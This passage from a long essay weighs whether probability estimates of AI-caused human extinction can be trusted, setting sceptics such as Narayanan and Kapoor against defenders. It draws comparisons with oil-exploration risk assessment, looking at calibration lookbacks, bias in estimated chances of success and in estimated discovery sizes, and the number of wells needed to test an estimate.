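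A simpler option is to set the weights using seed questions about measurable quantities, then use those weights to average the experts' stated probabilities of catastrophe. This is mathematically possible, but it assumes that people who give good ranges for quantities also give good probabilities for an unprecedented event, which is a separate question with its own evidence.

The seeds would also test the wrong part of the scale. Ten seeds show roughly whether an expert's 5% and 95% quantiles are in the right place. To check a 0.1% quantile, an analyst would need about 1,000 seeds just to expect one true value below it. Ruth's record shows that her 90% ranges are sensible, but it would look the same even if her estimates of one-in-a-thousand events were ten times too low.

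AI produces a constant supply of numbers that could serve as seeds, such as benchmark scores, computing capacity, company revenue and reported incidents, but most of them depend on how fast AI is advancing. If progress is faster than everybody expected, the true values will land in the top interval on one seed after another, and the model will give the most weight to whoever was most optimistic about capabilities that year. Calleo shows that adding more questions doesn't solve this, because if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand of them count for no more than about 15 independent ones. A panel on AI catastrophe would need seeds from fields that don't move together, such as cybersecurity losses, laboratory accidents and the speed at which governments pass laws.

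## The sceptical view: no method can calibrate an unprecedented catastrophe

Sceptics think the shortage of suitable seed questions rules out performance weighting for AI catastrophe, while the method's supporters treat it as a practical problem. Sceptics also think the oil industry's controlled process can't be used for AI catastrophe, because a company can correct its geologists' estimates only after it has drilled some wells.

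Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest version of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that people can give probabilities for unique events, and they don't mind researchers or companies doing so, but they object to governments using estimates of AI existential risk to justify restrictions on AI. A government that limits people's freedom must be able to explain why, they argue, and it can't do so with a number that has no visible basis. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

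### Where a probability gets its authority

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a doubter with a record of similar events (a reference class), a reliable theory or a good personal record. Car insurers have a reference class, and although their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they count, they can tolerate that variation. Even events that seem unique often have a reference class. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

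A geologist in an undrilled basin has no local wells to count, but does know how drilling turned out in other basins. Human extinction caused by AI is much further from any precedent. People have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about.

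A theory can sometimes substitute for a record of past catastrophes. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and government decisions, and no comparable theory covers those.

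Extrapolation can go badly wrong even with plenty of data. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths followed a clear statistical pattern, and extended the pattern to the whole human race. This gave a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists would cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the pattern held over three powers of ten, and titotal had to extend it over another seven. The pattern's exponent had also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the years, and over seven powers of ten that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

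Without a record or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, with few quantitative models. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which takes the danger seriously, concedes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of doom.

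These objections reached a wider public after Anthropic's head of alignment science gave his estimate of more than 10% in September 2026. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complained that most people would take such a number for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting AI extinction. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

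In November the psychologist Steven Pinker challenged the writer Scott Alexander, who has put the chance that AI causes human extinction between one in five and one in three. Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that this is higher than the betting odds of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison makes Alexander's estimate sound absurd, but that isn't an argument against it. Anyone can score the betting odds once Republicans choose a candidate in 2028, but Alexander gave no date for extinction, so nobody will ever be able to show that his estimate was too high.

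### Why a good record may not help

Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the better record is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate. A forecaster can be excellent on ordinary questions and still give rare events far too high a probability, and that error would hardly change their score on the usual measures.

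They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always reports the true figure. The other does the same, but reports 1% whenever the true figure is lower. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score, an evaluator would need about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

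The numbers are this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference between them, and partly because only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough with either score. A simpler check needs even fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the estimates are probably too high, because there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no events if each true probability were 1%.

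A patient evaluator could detect a habit of overestimating rare events, although Narayanan and Kapoor call such a habit "simply empirically undetectable". But the test would have to use events like bank failures and lightning strikes, and Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that skill at one kind of question carries over to a very different kind.

They suspect that scoring also pushes estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, so anyone unsure about a tiny probability should lean towards the top of their range. This is less damaging than it sounds, because someone who finds 1% and 0.01% equally plausible should say about 0.5% anyway, which is the chance of the event given what they know.

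The 2022 tournament avoided waiting for the outcome by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works when effort brings people closer to the truth. If there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to predict the others is to start from the last published median, so the estimates could converge without becoming more accurate.

### Numbers without arguments

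In one survey that titotal discusses, AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The range is so wide partly because the probability of extinction has no natural lower limit above zero. By contrast, someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is between 10,000 and a billion, so the guess can't be wrong by more than a factor of 100,000.

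Modesty can also produce a large error. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. Scientists put the chance at about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's estimate is about 700 times too high. If he were a respected figure in his field, others might take 5% as their starting point, and it would soon look like a consensus.

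Some philosophers object that writers on existential risk give strong claims a small but non-trivial probability without arguing for it. A writer says a scenario surely has "at least a 1% chance", and because the stakes are enormous, 1% is enough for the argument. But at most 100 mutually exclusive scenarios can have a 1% chance each, and anybody can invent thousands. Pascal's wager, that even a small chance of a God who rewards belief makes it rational to believe, has the same weakness, because a critic can imagine another god who punishes belief.

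The charge is fair against anyone who treats 1% as the default, but it doesn't show that the right default for AI is one in a million. That figure needs an argument too, and people who find the danger plausible and those who find it fanciful can't settle the matter by each demanding that the other side prove its case first.

### What drilling has and extinction lacks

The sceptics' case depends on four differences between an oil prospect and an AI catastrophe.

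| | Oil prospect | AI extinction | Consequence for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Companies drill hundreds of wells | It can happen only once | Nobody can compare stated probabilities with a frequency |
| Speed | Drilling gives an answer within months or years | Forecasts often run to 2100 | Forecasters don't learn from their errors in time |
| Reaction | The rock is the same whatever the geologist says | People may act on the forecast | A false alarm and a successful warning look alike |
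| Survivors | A dry hole costs money, and the team reviews it | Nobody is left to review anything | Every record that anyone can consult shows no extinction |

These differences matter less for smaller catastrophes. If AI killed a million people, nearly everyone would survive to study what went wrong, and forecasters could score their estimates.

Whatever the threshold, people's reactions to the risk still complicate the estimate. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasted AI with an asteroid, for which astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision if nobody intervenes, and someone else can estimate the chance of deflecting it. The reader argued that AI has no such baseline, because human activity creates the risk and companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, since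 the 2026 Delphi study asked experts for one estimate under current policies and another with extra precautions. But the experts may have had quite different ideas of what "current policies" would include by 2030.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Even a good theory can't support an extremely small probability by itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole. Physicists had argued that the risk was negligible. Ord and colleagues pointed out that such an argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. The full probability is

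P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Suppose also that the risk would be one in 1,000 if the argument were flawed. The chance of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

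One in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers don't need retracting. Experts also make mistakes when lives depend on the answer. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their model.

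An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk of one type of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong, more than a million times the risk it had calculated. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people can only ask the question on a planet that has survived, however dangerous the universe is.

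Once they had corrected the flaw, the estimate fell to less than one in a trillion per year. A safety argument can therefore be wrong even though the danger is as small as it claimed, or smaller. This matters because the result depends heavily on the risk that remains if the argument fails:

| Result of the argument | Chance it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
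| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 5% | 90.4% |

Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what to put in the third column. Their argument is a good reason not to believe "one in a billion", but it doesn't show that the true risk is one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist, in remarks at Oxford, put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues' argument is also a good reason to ignore that figure, because no human argument is that reliable.

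An oil company working with chances of 10% to 50% can usually ignore this correction. In the debate about AI, it counts against both extremes. Someone who is 99.9% sure of doom should allow for being wrong, and so should someone whose preferred theory puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. If that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is wrong, the total risk is about 0.1%. A forecaster could reach a figure close to the superforecasters' 0.38% just by doubting the theory.

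Separate arguments can reduce the doubt. The main safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave three. The first was that black holes would evaporate. The second was that a black hole that didn't evaporate would have to lose its electric charge to be dangerous, and probably couldn't. The third was that if both of these points were wrong, cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that we can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red team" that tries to prove the danger is real, which goes further than oil companies' reviews do.

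### Deciding without a reliable number

Defenders of the estimates often concede that the numbers are poor. Price (2023), a philosopher who used to direct a Cambridge centre on existential risk, accepts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, disputed and based on expert judgement. But he sees no alternative to using them when we have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options.

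For the well that breaks even at an 11.1% chance of success, a manager who refuses to drill because nobody can know the chance makes the same decision as one who thinks it is below 11.1%. Suppose a government values avoiding human extinction at $100 trillion, which is about a year of the world's output and surely too little, and a safety rule would halve the risk. If the rule costs $10 billion, it is worth having at any probability above 0.02%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both well above that, so the government doesn't need to know who is right. If the rule costs $1 trillion, the threshold rises to 2%, which lies between the two estimates, so the government has to decide which group to believe.

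Rough numbers can therefore guide some decisions and not others. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes interval probabilities, which give a range where a single figure would be too precise. The decision-maker still has to choose which end of the range to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a regulator can use the upper end to be cautious or the lower end to avoid unnecessary rules. Whether the $1 trillion rule passes depends on which end of the 0.25% to 12% range the regulator uses.

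Sceptics can answer that the effect of the rule is as uncertain as the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, and added that nobody can be sure whether a given policy would make catastrophe more or less likely. If a rule is equally likely to halve the risk or raise it by half, it isn't worth paying for at any probability. This is a good answer to the calculation above, but it creates a problem for their own position, because they also wrote that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk". A reader asked how they could know that if the uncertainty is so great.

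An argument that seems to avoid estimating a risk can easily depend on an estimate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried to be, but he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because the stakes are so high. He writes that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they will save more than eight million lives in expectation. That is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points. But if the total risk is 0.38%, they would have to remove more than a quarter of it, and if it is one in a million, a cut that large is impossible.

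In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities reveal the key uncertainties and show who predicts AI progress accurately. The point about uncertainties is sound, but the point about accuracy doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because they already accept forecasts of AI milestones and object only to forecasts of extinction.

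The Challenger disaster is better evidence for Price's view. No shuttle had been lost before it, but NASA's engineers put the risk of losing one at about 1 in 100 launches, far closer to the programme's final record than the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. But the engineers knew the shuttle in detail, and nobody knows a future superintelligent AI that well.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Price borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison between an emergency room, which accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. He applies the emergency room's standard to AI extinction, so the burden of proof falls on people who dismiss the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reason more like a court, because they think the state should restrict people's freedom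 only when it has a justification that reasonable people can't reject.

Taken literally, Price's standard may be impossible to meet. He suggests that we should accept no more risk from AI than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. Ord and colleagues' reasoning implies that no single argument about AI could be reliable enough to show that the risk is that low. Price answers the worry that tiny probabilities would forbid everything by saying that experts' estimates for AI are "very far from tiny", but the sceptics reject those estimates.

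### Policies for a wide range of probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to adopt policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would be useful even if the risk were negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* they call these "no regret" policies and list early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, research funding and more technical expertise in government. The aim is resilience, meaning that society can limit the damage whatever goes wrong. They also want governments to collect better evidence about how people actually misuse AI.

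By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had become more specific about what they oppose. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe a scale of "extraordinary" interventions. A measure ranks higher if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm or bypasses normal government procedures. Higher-ranked measures need more justification. They rank voluntary pre-release tests of new models fairly low, and they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted.

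Other writers would spend less time estimating the probability and more time describing what might happen. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that with advanced AI, people can't even imagine all the relevant events, let alone give them probabilities, so analysts need detailed scenarios as well as numbers. Harford tells of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't consider that people might want it in laptops and game consoles. Even an accurate forecast could have left the company with the wrong products. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking which assumptions matter most, what evidence would change the assessment and which measures would work under many conditions.

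This advice is sensible for cheap measures, which are easy to justify at almost any probability, but it is less convincing as a complete policy. The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence also asked whether policies shouldn't help if the risk is high, as well as if it is negligible. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, whistleblower protection and incident reports may be far too little, and a government that does nothing more is relying on the risk being low.

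Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend, more cautiously, that governments promote competition, including through the open release of AI models. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A policy that helps if the risk is 0.01% but does harm if it is 10% isn't robust, so a government must decide, at least roughly, which figure is closer to the truth before adopting it.

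## Did oil companies' estimates improve, and did the methods cause it?

Oil companies can compare their old estimates with results, which sceptics say nobody can do for AI extinction. Several companies and governments have published these comparisons, known as lookbacks. Some companies made commercial discoveries in a much larger share of their wells after they adopted formal risk assessment, but whether their estimates improved is less clear. A company can raise its success rate just by no longer drilling the prospects it rates lowest, even if its estimates are no better than before.

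### Success at BP and Amoco

BP and Amoco reported the largest change. In the late 1980s, fewer than 20% of their exploration wells were commercial successes. McMaster and Carragher put the later figure above 60% in their text and above 50% in their chart. The companies' discoveries averaged about 700 million barrels of oil equivalent a year in the late 1980s, fell below 500 million in the early 1990s, and rose to over a billion in the late 1990s, so the success rate did not rise just because they switched to small, safe prospects.

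The success rates from different years aren't directly comparable, though. The chart covers BP alone until 1990, then both companies, and then the merged company from 1999. The mix of wells also changed. High-risk wells, those with less than a 20% chance of success, fell from more than half of the total to about a tenth.

Suppose high-risk wells succeed 10% of the time and all others 35% of the time. If 60% of the wells are high-risk, the overall success rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35% = 20%. If only 10% are high-risk, it is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 35% = 32.5%. The change in mix alone would have produced this increase, even if geologists had not become any better at estimating. The 10% and 35% are assumptions, and a wider gap between them would explain more of the rise. With 5% and 42.5%, the overall rate would go from 20% to about 39%.

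Seismic imaging improved in the same years. In *Benchmarking exploration predictions and performance using 20+ yr of drilling results*, Rudolph and Goulding found that ExxonMobil's exploration wells had a 10% to 15% higher success rate with three-dimensional seismic images than with two-dimensional ones. If those are percentage points, adding them to 33% gives 43% to 48%, most of the way to BP's 50%. But the effect of better imaging overlaps with the effect of choosing low-risk prospects. A good seismic image is one reason a prospect counts as low-risk, and companies tend to pay for expensive surveys where the geology already looks promising. BP and Amoco also left unpromising countries and basins, which would have raised the success rate too.

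Formal risk assessment may have helped produce the new mix, since companies had to identify which prospects were high-risk. But they could have done that with estimates that only ranked prospects in roughly the right order, even if every estimate was ten percentage points too low.

Those who credit the process mostly rely on experience. Alexander and Lohr (2000), in *Risk Analysis*, say that lessons from several years of practice improved the process, and they recommend training, oversight and close tracking of results. They also note that some people still ask, "Is it worth the effort?" Bond and colleagues cite a personal communication from Robert Otis, who assessed risk at Chevron and later joined their consulting firm. Otis credited rigorous review with the greatest gain in predictability there. A better test would include a company that bought the same seismic surveys and left the same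 basins but kept its old way of estimating. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Luck is unlikely to explain BP's and Amoco's results, because Amoco alone drilled at least 28 exploration wells a year. Luck matters more in comparisons between companies. *The Role of Serendipity, Randomness and Luck in Petroleum Exploration* (2019) found that the success of companies exploring off Norway between 1966 and 2005 varied no more than it would have by luck alone. In a global set of 8,906 wells from 2008 to 2017, luck accounted for 39% of the variation between companies in how often they found petroleum. The share was 29% in mature plays, where companies had drilled many wells, and 67% in emerging ones. In frontier plays, where companies had the least experience, it was 100%, so there was no sign that any company was better than the others.

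### Chances that were too low

ExxonMobil has one of the best published records. AAPG's summary covers 553 wildcats (exploration wells on untested prospects), about 30% of which were economic successes. Rudolph and Goulding found that the chance estimates for wells from 1994 to 2015 were unbiased overall. The estimates also separated high-risk prospects from low-risk ones.

However, some errors cancelled out. Prospects with direct hydrocarbon indicators (seismic signs of the petroleum itself) succeeded about twice as often as the rest, and more often than ExxonMobil had predicted. If the estimates were right on average but too low for these prospects, they must have been too high for the others. The study is good evidence that a company can get its average right, but company insiders wrote it. Its data also start in 1994, so it can't show whether earlier estimates were worse.

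Outsiders have found larger errors. *Pre-drill Assessments and Drilling Outcomes in Mexico in 2018–2022* (Milkov, 2022) used public records from 21 companies. The 80 wells with known results had an average Pg of 35%, which implies 28 discoveries, but 46 of them (58%) found petroleum. If the estimates had been right and the wells independent, the chance of at least 46 discoveries would have been about 0.0015%.

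| Stated Pg | Wells | Average Pg | Discoveries expected | Discoveries made | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or less | 8 | 17% | 1.4 | 4 | 50% |
| 21–40% | 52 | 30% | 15.6 | 27 | 52% |
| 41–60% | 18 | 53% | 9.5 | 13 | 72% |
| 61–80% | 2 | 71% | 1.4 | 2 | 100% |

The estimates were too low in every band. They were somewhat useful for choosing between prospects, since prospects rated above 40% succeeded more often than those rated below. But the two lowest bands succeeded equally often, and the average Pg was only eight points higher for the discoveries (38%) than for the dry holes (30%).

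Earlier records show the same bias. For 300 wells off Norway between 1990 and 2002, the average Pg was 29% and the success rate 45%. For 126 wells in the Netherlands between 2005 and 2018, the figures were 53% and 64%. Milkov concludes that the industry's estimates have not improved in 30 years. The three countries have different geology, so the figures give only a rough idea of the trend, but explorers in Mexico were still making an error that had shown up in Norwegian data two decades earlier. A company could have corrected much of this error by comparing its estimates with the local base rate.

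Part of the bias may come from the definition of success. BP also made more discoveries than it predicted over the 15 years that Harper reviewed, but the gap shrank considerably when he left out the uneconomic ones. BP's geologists may have been estimating the chance of a useful discovery while the company counted any discovery. The placement of wells also makes the bias look smaller than it is. In a debate reported by GEO ExPro, Bill Wilks of Merlin Energy Resources pointed out that companies rarely drill the highest point of a structure, where petroleum is most likely to collect. A well lower down has a smaller chance of success than the prospect as a whole, so a success rate above the prospect's Pg is even more surprising.

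Companies also misjudged which conditions were most likely to fail. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Analysing dry exploration wells* covers more than 300 targets that companies drilled between 2007 and 2019. In the Norwegian Sea, companies had named the source rock and migration as the main risk for 22% of targets, but problems with these caused more than 40% of the failures. Traps worked more often than predicted. A company can therefore set Pg too low overall while being too confident about one of its factors.

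### Sizes that were too high

Companies have made the opposite error about volumes, overestimating how much petroleum they will find. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, now called Sodir, has compared companies' estimates with their discoveries since the 1990s, according to its *Exploration look-back analyses*. It first checked applications for drilling licences, in which companies had overstated the size of later discoveries by an average factor of 2.2. Because companies competing for a licence might exaggerate, it then checked the estimates they made just before drilling.

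| Period of drilling | Average overestimate of size |
|---|---|
| 1990–1997 | 2.5 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.5 times |
| 2007–2016, oil | 1.4 times |
| 2007–2016, gas | 2.1 times |

The directorate warns against comparing the oil figure directly with the earlier ones, though it appears to show progress, because the earlier figures were based on whole wells, while the latest study counted each target in a well separately. The companies' ranges were still too narrow. A range from P90 to P10 should contain 80% of discoveries, but it contained 58% of the oil discoveries and 47% of the gas discoveries. More than a third of each fell below the range.

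Later results are no better. GEO ExPro's *Using AI to Estimate Hydrocarbon Prospect Size* reports that only two of 33 Norwegian wells from 2015 to 2017 found more than the company had projected. In Britain, four of 26 recent discoveries did. The energy research firm Westwood has estimates and results for 220 discoveries worldwide since 2008, and 78% were smaller than the median (P50) estimate.

Such counts can exaggerate the bias. Westwood assumed that the published figures were P50s, but companies often quote the mean, which a few giant fields pull above the P50. In Westwood's data, the P10 is on average 8.3 times the P90. With a typical skewed distribution that wide, about 66% of discoveries should be smaller than the mean. If the published figures were means, the observed 78% is moderately above the expected 66%, rather than far above 50%. Even if the Norwegian estimates were means, though,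 about 11 of the 33 wells should have beaten them, and only two did.

Errors in the estimated chance of a discovery and in its estimated size partly cancel out. The Norwegian wells of 1990 to 2002 made about one and a half times as many discoveries as expected but found only 55% of the expected volume, so the average discovery was just over a third of the expected size. In Mexico the total came within 11% of the forecast, but individual estimates were up to 12 times too low or 190 times too high. After the first 53 wells the companies had found only half of what they expected, and a few large discoveries near the end made up most of the shortfall.

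A correct total can therefore hide poor estimates, and the errors don't cancel for a company that needs each discovery to be big enough to develop. Herrington, Archer and colleagues (2018), in *Can oil and gas exploration deliver on prediction?*, say that companies usually judge geological risk well in proven plays, but that the chance of economic success is much lower than they predict because the discoveries are too small.

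Companies remain overconfident even after they have found the oil. Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, studied 71 Norwegian fields that began producing between 1995 and 2020. Companies forecast a field's production after drilling into it and building detailed computer models. Yet the fields produced about 20% less than forecast in their first five years, and after four years only about half were within a range that should have held 80% of them. The forecasts also appeared to get worse over three decades, so better technology and repeated misses don't seem to have been enough to correct them.

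### Two methods on the same wells

ExxonMobil provides the clearest evidence that a method can improve estimates of Pg. In the basin off Guyana and Suriname, its system for scoring seismic signs of petroleum gave most prospects less than 50%, yet most of them succeeded. The layers there slope very gently, which makes the usual signs faint. Liza, a prospect that ExxonMobil drilled in 2015 and that became a major oil field, had scored 40% on the seismic signs and 22% on the geology.

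*Integrated and improved direct hydrocarbon indicators* (Monigle, Hedayati and Goulding, 2025) describes what the company changed. Geologists now start from global base rates and consider which seismic signs a prospect should show, given its shape. A machine-learning algorithm scores the signs, and the geologists use the score to raise or lower the geological estimate. They lower it if they expect a clear sign and don't see one.

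The company then tried the new method on past wells, using only what it had known before drilling and hiding the wells' identities. The Brier score improved from about 0.23 to 0.15. The earlier score was little better than the 0.25 it would have got by always estimating 50%. The gap between the average estimates for successes and failures grew from about 15 percentage points to 30.

Both methods assessed the same wells, so the gain can't come from drilling safer prospects. Some of it may come from hindsight, because the company designed the new method after learning where the old one had failed and calibrated it on about 40 past reservoirs. The company has since drilled another 20 reservoirs, and its predictions in the Guyana basin have followed the actual success rate more closely.

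The result supports keeping records and testing methods against them more than expert review. ExxonMobil had results from more than 400 drilled prospects with seismic scores, and much of the change was replacing experts' scores with an algorithm's. Monigle and colleagues say a "risk-averse culture" under the old system had kept scores so low that prospects scored above 40% generally succeeded.

### One hundred explorers, eleven wells

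Lookbacks usually assess a company's final estimate, which colleagues and reviewers have already discussed. In *Forecasting abilities of individual petroleum explorers*, Milkov tested how well explorers forecast on their own by asking 104 of them about eleven future wells, some of which companies drilled in late 2018 and 2019. Most had a master's degree or doctorate and more than 16 years in the industry.

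Survey participants gave very different chances of success for the same well, and their average estimates barely separated the discoveries from the dry holes. When they had to choose an outcome instead of giving a probability, they did only slightly better than random guessing. A higher degree made little difference, experience helped slightly, and spending longer on the survey didn't help.

Explorers who had proposed a prospect or seen a company's private data on it gave worse estimates than those who had only the short public summary. Attachment to their own prospects could explain this. But each of these insiders knew only some of the wells, and if those wells happened to have surprising results, the insiders would look worse for reasons unrelated to bias.

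Milkov calls the findings preliminary because many of them rest on small datasets. The survey collected 7,068 answers, but they covered only eleven wells. Suppose five of the wells had a true chance of success of 20% and six had a true chance of 40%. Even if a geologist knew each well's true chance, the five poorer prospects would have a success rate at least as high as the six better ones about 27% of the time. The survey is better evidence that experts disagree, because measuring disagreement doesn't require drilling.

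It also doesn't refute the case for a controlled process, because its supporters never claimed that individuals estimate well alone. Milkov says that averaging the explorers' answers may have improved the estimates of Pg. But the company process doesn't guarantee that discoveries get higher estimates than dry holes either. At one company that took part in 25 Norwegian wells between 2011 and 2015, the average Pg was 27% for the dry holes and 25% for the discoveries.

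### Prospects below 15%

The oil record would be most useful for estimating AI risk if it showed how often prospects with very low estimates succeed. Mike Forrest, an exploration consultant with almost 50 years in the business, offers a rule of thumb in a column for Hart Energy. He advises companies to avoid prospects with an estimated chance of success below 10% to 15%, because in practice that "usually means 1% commercial success".

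If he is right, estimates at the low end are about ten times too high. Part of the gap could come from comparing a geological chance with commercial results, but probably not all of it. In ExxonMobil's new plays, about 20% of wells found petroleum and 10% were economic, so about half of the discoveries were worth developing. At that rate, a 10% geological chance would mean a 5% chance of commercial success.

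Forrest gives no counts, and personal experience is a poor way to measure a rate this low. Even if the true rate were 3%, someone who watched 50 such wells would have a 22% chance of seeing none succeed.

Company lookbacks give him some support. Harper found that BP rated its low-chance prospects too high and its high-chance prospects too low. Otis (1995), in *Five Year Look Back at Risk Assessment and Estimation of Hydrocarbon Volumes*, found the same at Chevron, where explorers had kept their estimates within a narrow range. The company's data suggested chances below one in eight for untested plays in areas without production. Random error would produce the opposite pattern, with low-rated prospects succeeding more often than estimated, so these explorers were probably reluctant to write very low numbers.

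Results at other companies were mixed. Anadarko Petroleum drilled more than 250 exploration wells between 2004 and 2018, but few were on prospects it had rated below 20%, and none of those succeeded. In Mexico, four of the eight wells rated at 20% or less succeeded, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the average estimate of 17% had been right. Before ExxonMobil changed its method, the lowest-rated third of its prospects in the Guyana basin also did much better than predicted.

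None of this tests an estimate of 1%. The lowest Pg among the drilled Mexican wells was 14%, although companies had rated some undrilled prospects as low as 7%. Monigle and colleagues describe the low end of ExxonMobil's database as poorly constrained, because fewer than ten prospects with weak seismic support were discoveries.

The low-rated prospects that companies do drill are also unusual. A company might drill one because the possible field is enormous, because its licence requires a well, or because a manager privately thinks the estimate is too low. If managers are often right about that, the drilled prospects will succeed more often than the undrilled ones would have. Low estimates will then look too pessimistic, because the record leaves out the prospects that everyone considered hopeless.

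### How many wells a check needs

Even a company willing to drill poor prospects would need to drill many of them to check its estimates. In SPE Norway (2017), the geophysicist Balakrishnan Kunjan simulated forecasters whose stated chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% were exactly right. Over the first ten wells, their success rates were too jumbled to tell the forecasters apart. The rates were only starting to settle after 100 wells.

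A standard formula gives the number of wells for a proper test. Suppose a company states a chance p, the right figure is a lower chance q, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the error. It also accepts a 5% risk of rejecting an estimate that was correct. It needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

independent wells.

| Stated chance | Right figure | Cases needed |
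|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 120 |
| 10% | 5% | 180 |
| 2% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 10,000 |

After 120 wells at a stated 30%, the company should have about 36 discoveries. If it has 27 or fewer, it can conclude that its estimates were too high. Each tenfold drop in the probabilities requires roughly ten times as many cases to detect an estimate that is twice the right figure. Detecting an error of that size in the superforecasters' 0.38% would take about 5,300 cases. These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, so more would be needed for prospects that share a play.

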